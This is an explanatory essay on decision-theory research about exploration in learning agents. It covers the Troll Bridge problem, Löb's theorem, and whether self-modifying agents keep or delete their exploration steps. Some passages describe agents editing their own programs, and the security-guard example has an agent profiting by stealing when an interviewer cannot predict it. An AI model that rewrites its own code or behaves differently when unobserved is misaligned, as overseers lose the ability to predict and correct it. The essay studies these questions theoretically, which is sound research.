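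This makes it hard to choose an exploration rate. A low rate loses little reward, but it leaves the agent with poor estimates for the actions it rarely takes.

### How little exploration is enough

A designer can let the exploration rate fall towards zero, as long as it falls slowly enough that a malicious trader can't survive. Theorists call this density-zero exploration because the share of rounds in which the agent explores goes to zero.

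Exploring with probability 2⁻ⁿ on step n is too little. The probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... add up to 1, so the agent explores only once on average in its whole life. The trader therefore loses its bet only finitely many times, and a rich enough trader can discourage a good action forever.

An agent that explores at a rate of 1/n does so infinitely often, but it may explore only a few times at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Cohen and colleagues noted this weakness in falling exploration rates. A trader could bet only at those steps, so the agent has to explore infinitely often on every set of steps that an efficient trader could pick out.

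To achieve this, the designer gives each such set X a positive weight p(X), with all the weights adding up to 1. If step n is the k-th member of X, then X contributes p(X)/k to the probability of exploring at that step. Suppose the set of all steps has a weight of 1/2 and the powers of two, starting with 2, have a weight of 1/4. At step 1,024, which is the tenth power of two, these sets contribute

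(1/2) × (1/1,024) + (1/4) × (1/10) ≈ 0.0255.

At step 1,023 they contribute about 0.0005. The contributions on each set add up to infinity, but the total probability of exploring at step n goes to zero as n grows.

Proving that the exploration happens is slightly harder, since the agent uses pseudorandom numbers. In the natural proof, a trader sells shares in "the agent explores today" and gets rich if exploration stops. *a difficulty with density zero exploration* noted that if the news about each step arrives very late, the trader might run up unlimited debts while it waits. The worry was later withdrawn, because the proof only needs some of the news to arrive within a predictable time.

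These results matter for premise 4 because an agent that deletes its exploration step at step 1,000,000 will have explored only finitely often. It is then no better protected than the agent that explores at a rate of 2⁻ⁿ, and a rich enough trader could make it misjudge the actions it no longer takes. This is a worst case, and a particular agent might keep sensible estimates after the deletion, though nothing guarantees that it will. In the discussion of *Two Major Obstacles*, one participant explained that theorists consider such traders because a logical inductor's behaviour is hard to analyse precisely.

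Density-zero exploration does little harm in the long run only if each action has only short-term effects. *Musings on Exploration* objects that the usual setting for these agents has this assumption built in, because it scores each round separately, so it can't represent a trap.

### Troll Bridge

Rules that protect an agent from spurious proofs can also lead it to a different bad conclusion. In *Troll Bridge*, a forum post presenting results by Sam Eisenstat, an agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason". Crossing safely is worth +10, not crossing is worth 0, and an explosion is worth −10. Appel's version uses the values 1, 0.5 and 0, which is the same problem on a different scale.

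In the proof-based version, the dumb reason is faulty logic. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and the arithmetic axioms the agent reasons with are inconsistent, meaning they prove a contradiction. The agent takes whichever action it can prove has the highest pay-off, and stays if there is a tie. It reasons as follows.

1. Suppose I cross, although I have a proof that crossing gives −10.
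2. I cross only if I have proved that crossing gives a better pay-off than that. My axioms then prove two different pay-offs for something I actually do, so they are inconsistent.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I do get −10.
4. So a proof that crossing gives −10 would make it true. By Löb's theorem, I can prove that crossing gives −10.

The agent doesn't cross the bridge. This is understandable for an agent that acts only on proofs, because a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. But the agent is certain the bridge would blow up if it crossed, which is odd because it ought to be unsure.

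Staying is a plain mistake for an agent that weighs probabilities. With these pay-offs, it should cross if it thinks the chance of an explosion is below one half. Suppose the agent has a version of the chicken rule that makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of zero, and the troll blows up the bridge only when the agent crosses because of this rule. The same argument then convinces the agent that crossing gives −10. If an explosion gave only −0.000001, crossing would be worthwhile unless an explosion were more than 99.99999 per cent likely, but the agent would still refuse because it has proved that crossing leads to an explosion.

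In the exploration version, the agent faces the bridge repeatedly. In a few rounds it explores, tossing a coin to decide whether to cross, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring. Suppose the agent has a proof that crossing gives −10 in some round, and crosses anyway. Since the proof made crossing look bad, the agent must have been exploring, or its logic must be inconsistent. The bridge blows up in either case, so by Löb's theorem the agent can again prove that crossing gives −10. An agent that uses logical induction may cross safely for a long time, earning +10 each time, until it finds this proof and stops. After that, it crosses only when it explores, so it sees the bridge blow up every time it crosses, which confirms its belief that crossing is bad.

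A commenter thought the reasoning was sane, because an agent that could cross only by being inconsistent had better not cross. The post's author replied that a chess player working out what a move would lead to shouldn't start by assuming "I would have to be insane to play it". Otherwise, the player might avoid a good move only because avoiding it makes playing it look insane.

*Troll Bridge* concludes that designers need the chicken rule to block spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, but that the rule also makes the troll's trick possible.

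### Whether the problem is fair

Appel disliked exploration steps but did not think Troll Bridge was a good argument against them. According to *Musings on Exploration*, one can design a similar troll for almost any method of exploring. If an agent overestimates actions it has not tried, the troll can blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses because of an overestimate. If an agent adds a bonus for what it expects to learn, the troll can blow up the bridge when the bonus is large. Even a person might never learn to cross if the troll reacted to the thought "I feel like doing something unusual". Because all these trolls sabotage the experiments by which an agent learns what its actions cause, Appel called the environment unfair and saw no reason to demand optimal behaviour in it.

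Appel thought Thompson sampling was the one exception, because it seemed to have no separate exploration behaviour for a troll to target. A commenter objected that it is vulnerable too, because it picks at random which environment to believe in. Appel replied that the troll needs to distinguish crossing because it looks best from crossing to explore, and that Thompson sampling has only one way of choosing. But Appel conceded that a troll could blow up the bridge whenever crossing was not the agent's highest-ranked action.

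The charge of unfairness fits learning agents better than agents that reason logically, a distinction *Troll Bridge* itself makes. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent may never learn to cross if every exploratory crossing ends in an explosion, but nothing is wrong with its reasoning. If it starts out optimistic enough about the bridge, it crosses in its first round and keeps crossing. The logical agent refuses to cross, regardless of its initial beliefs or how often it has crossed safely. The troll did not sabotage those safe crossings, so a lack of good experiments can't explain the refusal.

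### Acting unpredictably

Another objection is that exploration shows an agent what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which can differ from what happens when it takes the action routinely. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. Stealing during a random exploration step might benefit the agent, because the interviewer can't foresee it or may forgive a one-off lapse. But if the agent concluded from this that stealing is a good policy, the interviewer would see that in the code and not hire it.

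*Two Major Obstacles* gives a version with the $5 and $10 bills. The agent gets the money it takes, plus a much larger reward if a predictor expects it to take the five. The predictor knows exactly what the agent knows, so it can't tell when the agent will explore. Suppose the extra reward is $100 times the predicted probability of taking the five, and that one time in a hundred the agent explores by taking the action it rates lower. While it rates the five higher, it usually takes the five and gets $5 + $99 = $104. When it explores, it takes the ten and gets $10 + $99 = $109. It learns that the ten is better and switches. The predictor then expects the five only one time in a hundred, and the agent's usual reward falls to $10 + $1 = $11.

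The agent's estimates were all accurate for a single unexpected choice. For the same reason, an exploring agent will learn to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it. In this game, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The opponent can't foresee a random defection, so the agent gains from it.

### Predictable and early exploration

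*Predictable Exploration* considers the obvious remedy, which is to explore in a way that others can predict, and finds two problems with it. If the agent can also predict its own exploration, it again knows which actions it won't take, and its estimates for those actions become meaningless. And in a prisoner's dilemma, if the other player knows that the agent is about to cooperate, it can take advantage by defecting, so the agent would learn that cooperation leads to bad outcomes.

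The post suggests addressing the second difficulty by exploring over policies instead of single actions. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the other player's. If the estimate is 60 per cent, NicerBot might cooperate with a probability of 61 per cent. An opponent that predicts this has a reason to cooperate, and the agent can learn that following NicerBot benefits it. But a shrewder opponent might defect anyway, hoping the agent will adopt an even more generous policy.

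For the first, the post suggests letting an early stage of the logical inductor choose the policy. The early stage has had little time to compute, so it can't predict its own exploration, while other agents with more time can. The policy then responds to the beliefs of a later, better informed stage. It remains unclear how early the early stage should be, because it may choose a foolish policy if it is too early, and other agents may be unable to predict it if it is too late.

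*An environment for studying counterfactuals* points out that if the later stage makes the choice instead, the inductor already knows what the early exploration led to. It therefore knows which actions the agent will not take, and the problem of dividing by zero returns. The post proposes a test in which an agent receives an observation that reveals whether it is about to explore. The agent can still compute sensible estimates for every action if it ignores the observation, but then it loses whatever else it could have learned from it. If it uses the observation, some actions have a probability of zero.

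In the comments, one reader called exploration a hack, arguing that an agent that has not finished thinking is naturally unsure what it will do, and that a good decision theory should need no other uncertainty. Another reader asked why, then, almost all algorithms for choosing between levers with unknown rewards explore. The first replied that it makes sense for those algorithms to explore in early rounds to gain information for later ones, but not to explore in a one-off decision just to give the alternatives a meaning. Nobody in the discussion had a formal theory that relied on natural uncertainty alone. With such a theory, an agent could delete its exploration step and still judge the actions it did not take.

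## When an agent would keep or add exploration

An agent may have a good reason to keep exploring until someone finds such a theory, according to the last comment on *Musings on Exploration*, a reply to Appel apparently written by Abram Demski. The commenter was not convinced that exploration fails to tile. A property tiles if an agent that has it is not motivated to remove it from its later selves. The commenter thought an agent would keep an exploration step if the step is actually useful and the agent can recognise this.

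The reply makes no difference for AIXI, because by the optimality inequality no rule can improve on what AIXI does. It matters for agents that get something from an exploration step that they could not get just by choosing well.

### A Newcomb problem with transparent boxes

The comment's example is the chicken rule, which an agent may need in order to reason about actions it will not take. The commenter compared the decision to keep this rule to the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. In the standard problem, a reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in a box if it expects the agent to take only that box. The agent can also take a second box, which always contains $1,000. In the transparent version, the agent sees the contents of both boxes before choosing, and the predictor fills the first box only if it expects the agent to leave the second one behind even after seeing them.

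An agent that sees the million would gain $1,000 by taking both boxes. But an agent that would take both never sees the million, because whether it gets into that situation depends on how it would act there.

The chicken rule works in a similar way. When an agent finds no proof that it will not take some action, whether it can reason sensibly about its options depends on what it would have done if it had found one. The agent would want to keep the rule if it judged it before looking for a proof, but would want to drop it if it judged it after finding one.

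The commenter thought that the same applies to exploration. One example is the agent that repeatedly chooses between $5 and $10 while a rich trader tries to discourage it from taking the ten. If the agent explores in one round out of a hundred, it eventually takes the ten in the other 99 and averages $9.95 per round. If it never explores, it may take the five forever. Exploring costs $5 in a round where the agent already knows that the ten is better, but this averages only five cents per round and can protect almost $5 per round. The agent keeps the exploration step if it judges the step over all rounds and can predict what the trader would do if it removed the step.

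The commenter also found it somewhat plausible that an agent could use the chicken rule to reason about whether the rule is worth following, and decide not to follow it in cases like Troll Bridge.

### Löb's theorem and high probability

According to the comment, exploration and the chicken rule may be less alike than they seem. Theorists understand tiling best for agents that act only on proofs. Löb's theorem largely determines how these agents behave. By this theorem, an agent that can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" can also prove P.

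Löb's theorem makes it hard for such an agent to trust a successor that uses the same axioms. The agent would like to know that any action its successor proves safe is safe. But it can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe itself, so it cannot leave any new safety questions for the successor to work out.

The commenter had learned that Löb's theorem fails if one replaces "I can prove P" with "I give P a probability of at least 0.95". For example, suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.05 and knows this. The statement "if I give rain a probability of at least 0.95, it will rain" is then true because its first half is false. If the theorem applied, the agent could conclude that it will rain. Demski similarly points out in *Comparing Payor & Löb* that one can think one's belief about something is very probably accurate without thinking the thing itself is probable.

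The proof of the theorem fails because uncertainty accumulates. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*, Demski worked out how much confidence an agent can lose in a single inference. If belief means assigning a probability above c, an agent that believes both "A" and "if A, then B" can conclude only that B has a probability above 2c − 1. With c = 0.95, that bound is 0.90, which is too low to guarantee that the agent believes B.

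A related result, Payor's lemma, needs only inferences from a statement to a weaker one, which is always at least as probable. Demski proved a version for probabilities but was not sure that its axioms were consistent. Kumar's *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* therefore uses a probabilistic logic already known to be consistent. These results mainly matter for cooperation between agents. For exploration, the important point is that Löb's theorem does not stop an agent that reasons with probabilities from trusting its later self.

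### When an agent trusts its later self

Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that any probabilistic agent tiles. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched such proofs in *Understanding Trust* for agents that maximise expected utility. In their terms, an earlier self trusts a later self if the earlier self, given the opportunity, would not prefer to modify the later one.

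Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent responds to an observation the way it would have wanted to commit to before seeing it. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $10. After tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that updates on seeing heads refuses, because paying would only lose it $10. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45, so the updateless agent pays.

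An updateless agent could accept an exploration step that makes it do worse in some rounds if exploring in those rounds makes it do better in others. If what it does in one situation doesn't affect any other, it acts much like an agent that updates, and it has no such reason to explore.

The paper's simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. Every policy that includes self-modification has an effective policy with the same outward behaviour and no modification. If a policy has a robot rewire itself with a soldering iron, the effective policy has the robot only pretend to, then act as it would have after the rewiring. The theorem assumes Policy Fairness, which means that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. A policy with self-modification is then never better than its effective policy, so the agent never strictly prefers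 to modify itself.

An exploration step that overrides the agent's choice violates Policy Fairness. The restaurant agent that saw the empty dining room could delete the second-evening rule and then eat at the known restaurant, for a value of 0.6 from the second evening on. If it only pretended to delete the rule and tried to eat at the known restaurant, it would still end up at the unknown one, for a value of 0.583. Because Policy Fairness fails here, the theorem gives this agent no reason to keep the rule.

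Demski and colleagues were not satisfied with this theorem because a single calculation settles every decision in advance, so the earlier self never has to trust a decision it cannot predict. They therefore turned to agents that choose one action at a time.

Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability q, it expects $5q from pressing red and $10(1 − q) from pressing green. It therefore presses red if q is above 2/3, although two greens would pay twice as much as two reds. This agent would have a reason to turn itself into one that chooses whole policies.

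One way to prove that the agent has no reason to modify itself is to assume that such coordination failures never happen. Demski and colleagues called this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good. Their main theorem for these agents replaces it with five others:

1. A self-modification changes the agent's response to only one observation, and cannot force further modifications.
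2. Modifying a later response is worth exactly as much as pretending to modify it and having the new response anyway.
3. The agent expects its own search for the best pair of actions to do at least as well as the best pair it can name.
4. The later action that is best on its own is also best in combination with the agent's best present action.
5. The agent is certain that it will always take the action it rates best.

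Suppose the agent considers changing a later response. By the second assumption, the change is worth only as much as the new response. The new response is at most as good as the best one, and the agent is certain that it will choose the best one without any change, so it gains nothing by making the change.

### Whether an exploring agent meets the conditions

An agent that knows it explores one time in ten violates the fifth assumption, because it is only 90 per cent sure that it will take its best-rated action. The restaurant agent with the second-evening rule also violates it, because it is certain that it will take the lower-rated action. On the first evening, this agent estimates that it would gain 0.015 by changing that one response.

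An agent would meet the fifth assumption if it wrongly believed that it would always take the best-rated action. AIXI with added exploration has this false belief, so it trusts its later self and keeps the exploration step.

An agent that explores because it rates exploring best does not violate the fifth assumption. The restaurant agent with a prior of 1/4 is one example, and an agent that had realized its estimates depend on exploring would be another. The reply that exploration tiles when it is useful is most convincing for such agents, but their exploration no longer overrides their choice.

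The first assumption also excludes most exploration steps. Deleting the second-evening rule changes only one of the agent's responses, but deleting ε-exploration changes its responses to infinitely many possible observations. Demski and colleagues expected that theorists could relax this assumption considerably, but thought that some limit would remain for agents that learn. Such an agent cannot learn from experience how good a permanent modification is, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

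The fifth assumption is also in tension with the agent's need to judge actions it will not take. In the paper, the agent knows it will take its best-rated action but not which action that is. With enough time to think, it might find out, and it would then face the five-and-ten problem. If it explored, every action would be possible again, but it could no longer be certain of taking the best-rated one.

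The third assumption is demanding in another way. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They describe their results as mathematical sketches and suggest logical induction as a starting point for more realistic ones. But a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so an updateless agent that used them to choose its exploration might choose badly.

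### When the agent cannot compute the best policy

Everitt and colleagues gave their agent access to an optimal policy, so it always had a better policy to switch to. A real agent can switch only to a program it can find and run.

The comment on *Musings on Exploration* about the speed of sampling methods concerned posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling. If there are finitely many possible environments, each with finitely many states, an agent can do posterior sampling in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The commenter believed, but was not completely sure, that an agent cannot compute the Bayes-optimal policy in polynomial time.

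The restaurant example is far too small to need such shortcuts, but it shows how they compare. Suppose that the agent with a prior of 1/4 cannot work out that "try it once, then go wherever is better" is worth 0.67. Instead, it draws "excellent" or "bad" every evening according to its beliefs and acts as if the draw were true. With probability 1/4 it visits the unknown restaurant, which is worth 0.67. Otherwise it eats at the known one and draws again the next evening. If T is the value of this policy, then

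T = 0.25 × 0.67 + 0.75 × (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × T),

which gives T ≈ 0.654.

Suppose the agent deletes the random draw and always plans for the more probable case. It then treats the unknown restaurant as bad, never visits it and gets 0.6. Sampling is worse than the Bayes-optimal policy, as premise 1 requires, but better than the policy that would remain after the deletion. If the agent can see this, it keeps sampling. An agent that always planned for the more probable case would likewise have a reason to add the random draw.

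Even an agent that can find the Bayes-optimal policy might prefer to sample if the calculation is slow. If it ate at the known restaurant for three evenings while it calculated that policy, its value would be 0.6 + 0.9³ × 0.07 ≈ 0.651, slightly less than the value of sampling from the start.

The comparison still depends on the agent's beliefs. For the agent that saw the empty dining room, sampling every evening is worth only 0.594, so it would do better to delete the draw. Sampling beats planning for the more probable case only if "excellent" has a probability between 1/11 and 1/2. Below 1/11 a visit is not worthwhile, and above 1/2 the program that plans for the more probable case visits straight away.

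### Small errors that grow

An agent with limited computing power may also make mistakes when it edits itself. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, used Everitt and colleagues' model to study an agent whose choices fall short of the best expected utility by at most ε. On a scale from 0 to 1, they proved that the policy the agent has at step t can be worse than its initial policy by, on average, at most

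min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1).

They also showed that the loss can come within a factor of γ of this limit. The limit grows exponentially because discounting gives distant harm little weight.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent can get a reward of 1 at every step. It replaces its program with one that works for 44 steps and then does nothing forever. Measured from the first step, this loses only 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.0097, so an agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 could make the change. Measured from step 45, it loses all the reward it could have had. An agent that could not change its program and stayed within 0.01 of the best choice after every history would never lose more than 0.01, measured from any step.

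With ε = 0, the limit is zero and the result reduces to Everitt and colleagues' Theorem 16. For larger errors, we can no longer be certain what an agent will do with an exploration step. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.02 might keep the second-evening rule, which lowers its expected utility by only 0.015. It might also delete the rule carelessly and damage a part of its program that it won't need for a long time.

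Tětek and colleagues proved that if an agent optimises perfectly but has somewhat inaccurate beliefs, the limit on its loss is the same whether or not it can modify itself. The dogmatic restaurant agent deletes its exploration step and then does only as badly as an agent that has the same beliefs but never had the step.

These are worst cases, and the paper does not predict that every imperfect agent will decay. It leaves open whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to edit itself. Such knowledge might not help, because the agent could make the same errors when it reasons about them.

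### Each self postpones

All these calculations assume that the agent's earlier and later selves weigh future rewards consistently. Tětek and colleagues note that if an agent applies the same discounting at every step, only exponential discounting keeps its preferences consistent over time. An agent with another kind of discounting may want its later selves to explore even though it does not want to explore now.

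The following example is an illustration and does not come from any of these papers. Suppose that exploring costs 1 on the day the agent does it and returns 1.5 the day after. The agent counts today's rewards in full and all later rewards at half their size, however distant they are. It then rates its options as

exploring today: −1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25

exploring tomorrow: 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1.5 = +0.25

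never exploring: 0.

Each day, the agent would like to explore the next day. But when that day comes, the loss from exploring counts in full again, so the agent postpones it and never explores.

A realistic agent foresees this. It expects 0 if it leaves its program alone and 0.25 if it installs a rule that forces tomorrow's self to explore, so it installs the rule. The same foresight gave other agents a reason to delete an exploration step. If the agent wrongly expected tomorrow's self to explore anyway, it would see no need for a rule and would keep postponing.

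Whether the rule survives depends on when edits take effect. In Everitt and colleagues' model, an edit changes the policy only from the next step on. Suppose a rule makes the agent explore every day for a week. An edit on Monday can't cancel Monday's exploration, and the agent wants its later selves to explore, so it leaves the rule alone. The same is true on every later day, so the rule tiles. But if an edit can take effect before the day's action, the agent exempts itself on Monday and keeps the rule for the rest of the week. It does the same on each later day, so it never explores.

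With consistent discounting, the agent's present and future selves agree about exploring. If each day counts half as much as the day before, exploring tomorrow is worth 0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1.5 = −0.125. The agent then doesn't want to explore today or tomorrow, and would delete a rule that made it do so.

### When deletion follows, fails or reverses

An agent deletes its exploration step if it expects to do better with a replacement program that it can install and run, even after subtracting the utility lost in making the change. It must also be able to make the change before the exploration happens, and its errors in choosing must not outweigh the gain. If its preferences are consistent and it can run the Bayes-optimal policy, it expects a net gain from deleting exploration that overrides this policy whenever that exploration would lose more expected utility than the change would.

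An agent would keep its exploration steps if it does not foresee them, if it recognises that its estimates would become unreliable without them, or if every program that could replace its present one is worse. In the restaurant example, an agent that can choose only between sampling and planning for the more probable case keeps its sampling step at a prior of 1/4 and deletes it at 1/19.

An agent may add exploration if it now runs the worse of two available programs, or if its later selves would otherwise be more short-sighted than it wants. It could also do so if others reward it for its program as well as its behaviour. Suppose an employer reads the agent's code and hires only agents with an exploration step. Policy Fairness then fails in the opposite direction, and the agent installs the step if the job adds more expected utility than exploring loses.
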